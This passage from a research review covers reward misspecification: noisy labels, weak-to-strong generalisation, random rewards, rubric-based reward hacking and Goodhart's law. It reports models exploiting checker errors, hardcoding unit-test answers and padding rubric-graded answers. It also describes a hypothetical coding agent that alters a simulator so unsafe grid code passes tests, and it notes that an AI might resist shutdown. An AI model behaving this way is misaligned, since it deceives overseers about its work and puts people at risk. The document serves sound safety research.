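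The researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, and again used another reward model as a substitute for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to probable outputs, as the theory suggests, didn't consistently help. Both measures were much less predictive when calculated on a standard benchmark instead of on the training prompts.

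These measures can fail to predict how a reward model will affect training, as a small InternLM reward model in the study shows. Training Llama-3.2-1B with it lowered the true reward by 1.95, while training with the other twelve reward models raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT model acting as judge preferred the trained model's replies to those of the original less than 1 per cent of the time. But training OLMo-2-1B with the same reward model produced the largest gain of all 13. In both cases, its ordinary accuracy was 83 per cent and its harm-aware accuracy was 85 per cent.

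Razin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible even between language models that start with the same average true reward. Suppose two answers to a prompt are both excellent, but one reward model gives a high reward only to the first and another only to the second. A language model that sometimes gives the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. A language model with the opposite tendencies will learn faster from the second reward model. A developer therefore needs to know what the language model already tends to write to judge whether a reward error will help.

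## Learning a true pattern from wrong or simplified labels

Labels can be wrong in the same ways as rewards, and a model trained on wrong labels may copy the errors or learn the right answers anyway. Suppose a company trains a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and 30 per cent of the labels are wrong.

### Random and recognisable errors

If the labeller makes mistakes at random, 70 per cent of the labels on positive reviews are still positive. The best prediction for each review is therefore the same as with perfect labels, and a learner with enough data can get every review right, though it has to pool the labels of similar reviews to do so. The majority of 5 such labels is right 84 per cent of the time, and the majority of 25, 98 per cent.

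Now suppose the labeller reads only the first paragraph, and the longest 30 per cent of reviews all open with the view they go on to reject. Those reviews all get the wrong label. A learner that takes length into account can match the labels perfectly by reversing its answers for long reviews, but it will then judge only 70 per cent of all reviews correctly.

| Errors | Learner | Agreement with the labels | True accuracy |
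|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any good learner | 70% | 100% |
| All on long reviews | Notices length | 100% | 70% |
| All on long reviews | Ignores length | 70% | 100% |

A developer judging only by the labels would choose the learner in the second row. The learner in the third row is simpler but more accurate, because errors that follow a pattern act like random noise for a learner that can't detect the pattern. With enough data, a learner assigns the majority label to each group of inputs it can tell apart. Errors therefore do lasting damage only in groups where most of the labels are wrong.

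The contrast is sharper in reinforcement learning, where a model can produce whatever triggers a checker's mistake. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 76 per cent without the errors. Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when 30 per cent of rewards were reversed. In another experiment, on arithmetic tasks, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

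### Strong students and weak teachers

People who label data tend to go wrong on hard or unfamiliar cases, which a capable model may be able to recognise. OpenAI researchers studied this problem by using a small model in place of the human labeller. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained the small model on correct labels. They then used its predictions on new examples to train a larger model, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their main measure was the share of the gap that the student closed:

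performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In a side experiment on recognising images, the teacher's accuracy was 56.6 per cent. A student built on a stronger vision model reached 64.2 per cent when trained on the teacher's labels and 74.9 per cent when trained on correct ones. With the teacher's labels, the student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over the teacher, or 42 per cent.

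The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned a ten-million-fold range of training compute.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the weakest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
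| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students nearly always outperformed their teachers, but the results were weakest for predicting human preferences, which is what a reward model does in RLHF.

The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes, agreeing with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and 5 more on preferences, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

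Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller students, even though the learner that detected length had copied errors more faithfully. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has trouble fitting another model's mistakes, at least with limited data.

They also reduced the copying by training the student on a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's own current answer, with up to 75 per cent of the weight on the student's answer. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The method sometimes made results worse when teacher and student were close in size, and no method in the study worked well on all three kinds of task.

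To test how much the pattern of errors matters, the researchers kept the number of wrong labels fixed and changed which ones were wrong. In one test, the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could imitate it perfectly. The student hardly improved on the teacher. When the researchers replaced these errors with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a simpler test, they added a sentence to each question that gave the teacher's answer. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 to 0.2 per cent with ordinary training, and from about 80 to 5 per cent with the improved method.

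These tests matter because future models may be much better at predicting human mistakes than GPT-4 was at predicting a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues also point out that their student models had already been trained on human text about many of the tasks, which may have made good answers unusually easy to bring out. The image experiment is some evidence against this worry, because the vision models had learned from images without labels.

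### Why a student can beat its teacher

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The idea is easiest to follow with squared errors. Suppose the set of functions the student can learn includes the true one, and also includes the average of any two of its members. If training picks the member closest to the teacher's labels, then

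student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.09 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.05. The student improves because it can't reproduce the teacher's labels exactly. If it could, it would learn the teacher's own function, the disagreement would be zero, and the student would gain nothing. This fits the finding that students did badly when imitation was easy.

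For classification, the same paper derives limits on the student's error that depend on how accurate the teacher is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It also recommends against training the student for too long, since the student can eventually fit the teacher's errors.

Later proofs help explain where the improvement comes from. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a student that has already learned features for many tasks in pretraining. A teacher that can do only one of these tasks can bring out the relevant feature without destroying the others, so the student has abilities the teacher lacks. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies simplified networks in which only the last layer learns. In two of its cases, weak-to-strong generalisation occurs if and only if the part of the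 true pattern above a certain level of complexity is negligible compared with the teacher's error. Both results concern learners far simpler than a language model, but they support the view that weak labels mostly help a student use what it already has.

### Random and incorrect rewards

If pretraining supplies most of the ability, training might work even when the reward contains no information about the right answer. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before this training.

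| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved with every reward except the coin toss. Llama and OLMo models mostly performed about the same or got worse when the reward was random or wrong.

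The "wrong" rewards still carried some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them still reinforced largely correct reasoning. Rewards assigned at random can't help in this way.

Their explanation is that training strengthened a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code while solving a problem, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. Before training it did this in 65 per cent of its answers, and those answers were much more accurate than the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the figure to more than 95 per cent. Across the rewards, 58 per cent of the model's improvement came from problems where it switched from ordinary language to code.

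The researchers also tested the habit directly by making models start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". The table shows how often each model wrote code before any intervention, how accurate it was with and without code, and how the new opening changed its overall accuracy.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Change with the Python opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
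| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65% | 61% | 28% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 54% | 53% | 17% | +24.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 40% | 62% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98% | 21% | 40% | −2.8 points |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | n/a | 37% | −21.6 points |

The first model gained 15 points without any training, so at least part of its ability was there from the start. OLMo2-7B-SFT does better without code, so making it write even more would be useless. The box and wrong-answer rewards had made this model worse on their own, but they improved it when the researchers withheld rewards from answers that contained Python.

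It is harder to explain why a coin toss would strengthen any habit, since it rewards and penalises every kind of answer equally often. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a safeguard in the training method that limits how far one round of updates can move the probability of each word fragment. The usual limits are 20 per cent above and below the old probability. Above the upper limit, only penalties have an effect, and they lower the probability. Below the lower limit, only rewards have an effect, and they raise it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fragment with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can apply, and clipping can only push the probability up. Outputs that were already very likely therefore become likelier, whether they are right or wrong.

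### The contamination dispute

Wu and colleagues accept that random rewards strengthen what a model is already likely to produce, but they think that in this case the rewards strengthened memorised answers. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 per cent correctly. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8 per cent and answered 2.4 per cent correctly. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 per cent. The MATH-500 problems had almost certainly been in Qwen's pretraining data, a problem known as *contamination*.

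They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results, while random rewards gave unstable training and no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the correct reward on these problems gave partial credit for nearly right answers, while the random reward was still all or nothing.

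The original study contains similar evidence. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, published after the models' training data ended, the four substitute rewards changed the model's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping affected no more than 0.2 per cent of word fragments. Accuracy often rose when they turned clipping off and sometimes fell when they left it on, whereas Shao and colleagues had found no reliable gain without clipping. Random rewards also helped a non-Qwen model, a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from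 65.6 to 76.6 per cent in 100 steps, but training then became unstable and the gain disappeared.

Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination can't explain the gains, but they acknowledge that this Llama model's base model and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Their better evidence is that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, didn't improve in the same way. This suggests that memorised problems aren't enough to produce the effect, but not that the effect can occur without them.

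Their own theory is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If a model writes 16 answers to a problem and n are correct, replacing the true reward with a coin toss reduces the learning signal for the correct answers by an average of n(16 − n)/16 units. The reduction is 4 units when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

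Contamination probably accounts for much of the gain on MATH-500, but memorised answers can't explain all of it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, which suggests that it had learned methods as well as answers. But it stopped writing code when they retold the problems as different stories. Wu and colleagues also noticed Python code in its completions of truncated problems, so the coding habit and the memorised solutions may come from the same pretraining text. In a 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

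*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the effect of random rewards to find out what a model has already learned. At early stages of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones were still weak. Some runs with random rewards reached high accuracy, but only in mid-training, a stage that follows general pretraining. Random rewards therefore don't teach the true pattern the way a weak teacher's labels can. Those labels are right more often than not, so they favour good habits over bad ones, while random rewards help only if the habits they strengthen happen to be good.

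### Rubrics as rewards

Developers also simplify targets deliberately when no program can check an answer. For open-ended questions, they increasingly write a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid, and give each item a weight. A language model acts as grader and decides whether the answer meets each item. The reward is

score = (weights of good items met + weights of bad items avoided) / total weight

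Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. The rubric gives 5 points for saying that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 3 for advising the person to ask a doctor or pharmacist, and 2 for not telling them to stop taking the tablets. An answer that gives the warning but doesn't mention a doctor or pharmacist scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Adding a stock sentence about asking a doctor raises the score to 1. Adding a false claim about the dose doesn't lower the score, because no item covers the dose.

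*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a check for the correct answer is a rubric with one item. Rubrics can supplement such checks, for example by penalising bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone.

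In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain from rubrics is real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three leading models then judged the same answers by the same rubrics.

With the weak grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. The researchers took the items that the model had learned to satisfy according to its grader and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

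| Grader | Subject | Newly credited items that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39 to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63 to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15 to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19 to 28%, with no upward trend |

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In a third of the cases, the item had two parts and the grader accepted an answer that covered only one. In others, the grader gave credit for a point that the answer only implied, or for an answer on roughly the right topic.

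A stronger grader produced better models. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its improvement. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly can't detect problems that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the medical model trained using the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise.

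The likely cause is that 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on items that rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9 per cent was on items that required a claim to be correct or something to be absent. It is easy to list facts that a good answer should mention, but nobody can list every way an answer might be misleading or padded. During training the model satisfied more of the items that rewarded inclusion and slightly fewer of those that required correctness or absence. Its answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can satisfy many safety items by attaching stock disclaimers.

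The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because the researchers didn't retrain the model with differently balanced rubrics. They also ran each training set-up only once. The panel agreed with human experts on individual rubric items about as well as experts agree with one another, but this doesn't show that experts would agree with the panel about overall quality. Still, the omission is a recognisable error, like the labeller's mistakes on long reviews. The rubrics regularly gave too much credit to long answers full of claims, and the model could easily write more of them.

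Developers can watch for a grader's weaknesses without using a better grader. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score in the four main runs, and it peaked at about the same time. The weak grader's reward kept rising after the panel's score had peaked.

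*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of rubric items at each training step, so that no single template reliably earns a high score. This makes particular items harder to exploit, but errors that no item covers still don't lower the score. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faults in the rubrics before training begins.

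## When maximising a simplified measure makes things worse

The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics got better at satisfying them, but the panel preferred the original model's answers overall. Neth uses the term *proxy failure* for cases like this, in which maximising a proxy eventually lowers the true objective. The true objective may rise at first or fall from the start. A proxy can be wrong in many places without failing in this sense, so we need to know which conditions make the harm certain.

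### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart formulated his law for economic policy, stating that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest score also favours options with errors that happen to raise their score. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of an auction for an item worth $10. If each bidder is as likely to guess $2 too high as $2 too low, the winner has probably guessed too high.

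In the *extremal* variant, high proxy scores occur under conditions where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings are a poor guide to wind damage. The ideal gas law similarly becomes unreliable at high pressure.

The *causal* variant occurs when acting on a system changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. A planner might use wind speed measurements to decide where to build windmills, but a dense cluster of windmills slows the wind. In the *adversarial* variant, someone with different goals exploits the measure. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A model that hardcodes the answers to unit tests similarly earns a reward without doing the intended task.

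*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant isn't really Goodhart's law. The objection is strong when every option has the same amount of error, because the option with the highest score is still the best choice, even if it turns out worse than its score suggests. Uneven errors are more dangerous. An example on Arbital has five options worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by $2, and five that would each lose $20, with estimates typically off by $100. Someone who picks the highest estimate will choose one of the bad options about nine times in ten.

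The size of the rarest errors also matters. Suppose one option in 1,000 has a score that is too high by between 0 and 1,000 points, while true values rarely differ by more than a few points. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 10 options will usually get a good one, because probably none of them has a large error. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 will almost certainly get an option with a huge error, whose true value is about average. If the large errors occurred mainly on bad options, this choice would be worse than a random one.

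El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* law, under which extra optimisation is useless, from a *strong* law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the usual assumption that errors are unrelated to true values. They find that the basic result still holds when extreme values of both are very rare, but they construct a case where extreme errors are more frequent and overoptimisation occurs.

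### What happens to the features a proxy ignores

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that omit some of what people want. They describe the world as a list of features, such as happiness or beauty, and assume that people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one feature can increase only if another decreases. Each feature also has a minimum. The designer gives an AI system a proxy that rises with some features and ignores at least one. The system then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

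One of their examples is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table follows one possible path from a hypothetical starting point, where no feature can fall below zero.

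| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare attention left | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest possible proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses spare attention, so the proxy and the true value rise together. It then takes attention away from diversity and well-being, which raises the true value only until all four features reach 5. As the proxy rises by its last 0.14 points, the true value falls by 1.86 points. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, the true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two features the proxy contained.

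Their first theorem states that if the system settles on a state with the highest possible proxy score, every ignored feature is at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the attention this frees to increase revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the original score couldn't have been the highest possible.

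*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) connects this to the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 proof that people with several tasks shift effort from the hard-to-measure ones to the easy-to-measure ones. The paper argues that the problem gets worse as AI agents gain more tools, because the number of things that can go wrong grows with the number of combinations of tools, while evaluators can add checks only in proportion to the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The argument assumes that most combinations need their own checks, but many may not.

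The first theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad, since the gain in the measured features might be worth the loss of all the others. To prove harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called *compactness*. It requires that, for any given level of true value, all the states that reach this level and that resources allow lie within a bounded region, even when the features' minimums are ignored. Pushing any feature far enough up or down then leads to a state that either needs more resources than are available or falls below the given level. The condition tends to hold when each increase in a feature adds less value for the resources it uses than the one before.

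Their second theorem states that compactness holds if and only if every proxy that ignores a feature can do unlimited harm. Unlimited harm here means that, for any level of true value, fully optimising the proxy ends below that level if an ignored feature can fall far enough.

### When ignoring a feature does harm

Neth tests this condition on an example with two features, x and y. The true value is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to 20. Each further unit of a feature therefore uses twice as many resources as the one before it. The best state divides resources equally, so 2^x and 2^y are both 10, x and y are both about 3.32, and the true value is about 6.64.

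Maximising a proxy that counts only x drives y to 0. Since 2^0 is 1, that leaves 19 for 2^x, so x and the true value are both about 4.25. Someone who starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6, ends up 1.75 worse off, while someone who starts at (2, 2), which is worth 4, ends up 0.25 better off. Even from (2, 2), stopping early would be better. If the system first raises x as far as it can without lowering y, it reaches (4, 2), which is worth 6.

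Neth thinks compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it holds in this example wherever the system starts, whether or not the result is harmful. The second theorem guarantees harm only if y can fall far enough, which the minimum of 0 prevents here.

Compactness is too strong because it rules out any measure of true value that has a lowest possible level. If no state can have a value below 0, then the feasible states with a value of at least 0 include some in which a feature is arbitrarily low, and these don't fit in a bounded region. One could rescale the true values in Neth's example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how any states rank. Compactness would then fail, but the proxy would still lead from (3, 3) to a worse state.

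He proposes two conditions to replace it:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some ignored feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Full optimisation drives every ignored feature to its minimum, so under Minimal Balance it can't reach the best possible state. But it may still improve on the starting state, as it does from (2, 2). Under Actual Balance, full optimisation must leave the world worse off than it started. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state with y at 0 is worth more than 4.25, but not at (2, 2).

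Neth's conditions also require less information about true value than Compactness, which depends on a numerical scale. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only the set of best states.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. The first theorem already shows where optimisation ends, and the condition adds only that this end state is worse than the present. Neth supports it with the idea that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, which is plausible but won't be true of every feature. The condition is still useful because a designer without a formula for true value can ask whether any increase in the measured features could make up for a feature the proxy leaves out falling as low as it could go.

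The size of the harm matters too, because finding the true objective may take a lot of effort. Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the true value of the best possible state minus that of the state the proxy leads to. In the example, this is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Finding and maximising the true objective is better than maximising the proxy if the effort takes away less value than this. *Actual proxy loss* is the true value of the starting state minus that of the state the proxy leads to, so a positive loss means that doing nothing would be better than using the proxy. The loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

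All these results concern the long run. They don't show how soon the true value starts to fall or how much it rises first. In the recommendation example, the true value stays above its starting level until the proxy reaches 14 out of a possible 14.1. A weaker system might never get that far. Neth acknowledges that predicting the short run would require stronger assumptions about how the system moves from state to state. He also notes that his model mostly leaves out uncertainty and the actions of other agents.

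### Proxies that count every feature

The first theorem doesn't apply to a proxy that includes every feature but gives them the wrong weights. In Neth's example, maximising the proxy 3x + y makes 2^x three times 2^y, so x is about 3.91 and y about 2.32. The true value is then 6.23, only about 0.4 below its maximum. But if the proxy weights x at least 19 times as heavily as y, the system drives y to 0, just as if the proxy had ignored it.

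Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They show that, among the states in which no feature can increase unless another decreases, at least one proxy that rises with every feature leads to the worst state when maximised. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, their informal account of the work, gives the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely.

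Cross and colleagues also ask whether a designer could make a system safe by checking that it agrees with people about most states. In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction, which together have four possible settings.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
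| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The system values three of the four settings as people do, but a powerful optimiser would choose the crash. If people consider no state perfect, one wrong value is always enough to allow such a catastrophe. Twenty switches have over a million settings, so the check would have to rule out a mistake about every one of them. If people consider some states perfect, the check can be less strict, because the system must also undervalue all the perfect states before it is certain to choose the worst one.

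These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. The researchers admit that some of the proxies in their proofs are unnatural, such as one that matches human values almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst state. They considered estimating the probability of a catastrophe by treating simpler proxies as more likely, but found that they could make the estimate as high or low as they liked by changing how they measured simplicity.

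A limit on the largest error would give more protection than a limit on the number of errors. If a proxy is never wrong by more than 0.05, the state it ranks highest is within 0.1 of the best. Cross and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee such a limit in practice, since a tiny change to a proxy can create a large error in one place.

### Changing the proxy or stopping in time

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to keep the system from changing features that the measure omits. In the recommendation example, the system would then stop at a true value of 19.5, close to the maximum of 20. But it would have to protect features that nobody had specified.

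The other remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the rate at which it adds true value divided by the rate at which it uses up resources:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is the true value, C is the cost in resources and sᵢ is the amount of the feature. In the recommendation example, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). When revenue is 7 and diversity is 1, the sensitivity is about 0.07 for revenue and 0.5 for diversity, so a designer should switch to a proxy that rewards diversity.

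Under the paper's assumptions, maximising a proxy made of the most sensitive features improves the true value for a while, as long as the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the system may waste resources, switching it off at once is the only choice that is safe in the worst case, because it could destroy diversity for a trivial gain in revenue. If the designer instead keeps updating the proxy to contain the most and least sensitive features, and the system holds everything else constant, the process converges to the best possible state.

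Neth objects that this requires the designer to measure every feature and how much it matters at each stage, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The proof also relies on compactness, and on holding constant some features that may be impossible to measure. These objections are strong against the guarantee but weaker against the general practice of changing the proxy, since people can notice that diversity now matters more than revenue without having a formula for true value. Neth accepts that changing the proxy sometimes works, and that using several proxies at once sometimes does too, although they may all leave out the same feature.

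He also considers a less demanding strategy, "chill optimization". The designer maximises the best available proxy, stops if the true value begins to fall, and then looks for a better proxy. The designer only needs to know whether the true value is rising or falling. From (3, 3) in his example, the system could raise x to about 3.58 without changing y, giving a true value of 6.58. The designer would stop when y began to fall, having achieved nearly all the possible gain.

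The strategy doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the true value may fall immediately. It can also be hard to tell whether things are getting worse, especially when the effects of optimisation are delayed. The cause of a decline may be unclear too, since a natural disaster, for example, can lower the true value while the proxy is working well. An AI system might also resist being switched off.

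Stopping training at the first sign of harm can also mean abandoning a false proxy that would have helped later. In the five-output simulation by Shang and colleagues, the false reward slightly lowered the average true reward before raising it, so a developer who followed this rule strictly would have stopped after one step. Researchers have also worked on early stopping with formal guarantees, but these guarantees depend on assumptions about the size of the proxy's error.

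### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about human preferences to make it safe. They study *consequentialist* rewards, which depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. These rewards are attractive because a designer could, for example, reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

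They define a catastrophe as a result below some safety threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline, the *contemporary value*, is the best average result that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. It roughly represents the world before anyone deploys the AI system. An untrained robot, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The lower baseline, the *primordial value*, is the best average result from maximising a reward that contains no information about the designer's preferences. A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly chosen reward would be much more dangerous than the untrained one, because it might rearrange the world into something with almost no value to people.

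For example, a coding agent might manage the software for an electricity grid and earn rewards for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. If most outages happen because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, the agent could reduce outages by raising the limits at which the sensors do so. It could then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer could correct the reward once somebody noticed the problem, but there may be too many possible failures to rule them all out in advance.

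The main theorem states that a proxy that keeps a fully capable agent above the safety threshold must satisfy

I ≥ D / p

where I is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward. D measures how far the threshold is from the result of maximising a random reward. The *attainability*, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome with the highest such chance.

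If the threshold is 0.5 and the random-reward baseline, including an allowance for its variability, is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two replies provides at most one bit, so a proxy built from comparisons alone would need about 4 billion of them. A reward model built from a pretrained language model can also draw on what people have written about their preferences, so it might be able to meet the requirement.

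Dividing by p, which makes the requirement so large, is necessary because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Any one safe outcome may be unreachable, so the proxy has to rank a reachable safe outcome above every reachable unsafe one. This is like having a list of about 1/p safe outcomes to try in turn.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. They count everything it will ever observe as a single outcome, which might take terabytes to describe, and estimate that the list would need millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, picking out a safe one takes only about 10 bits. The terabyte estimate holds only if safe outcomes are an extraordinarily small fraction of all outcomes, which may be true but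 doesn't follow from the theorem.

The most doubtful assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning one outcome's reward gives no information about any other's. Human preferences aren't independent in this way, since someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will also object to one on Tuesday. The paper extends the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, but still assumes independence between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this extension may not help much, because similar outcomes are often either all possible or all impossible, so a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

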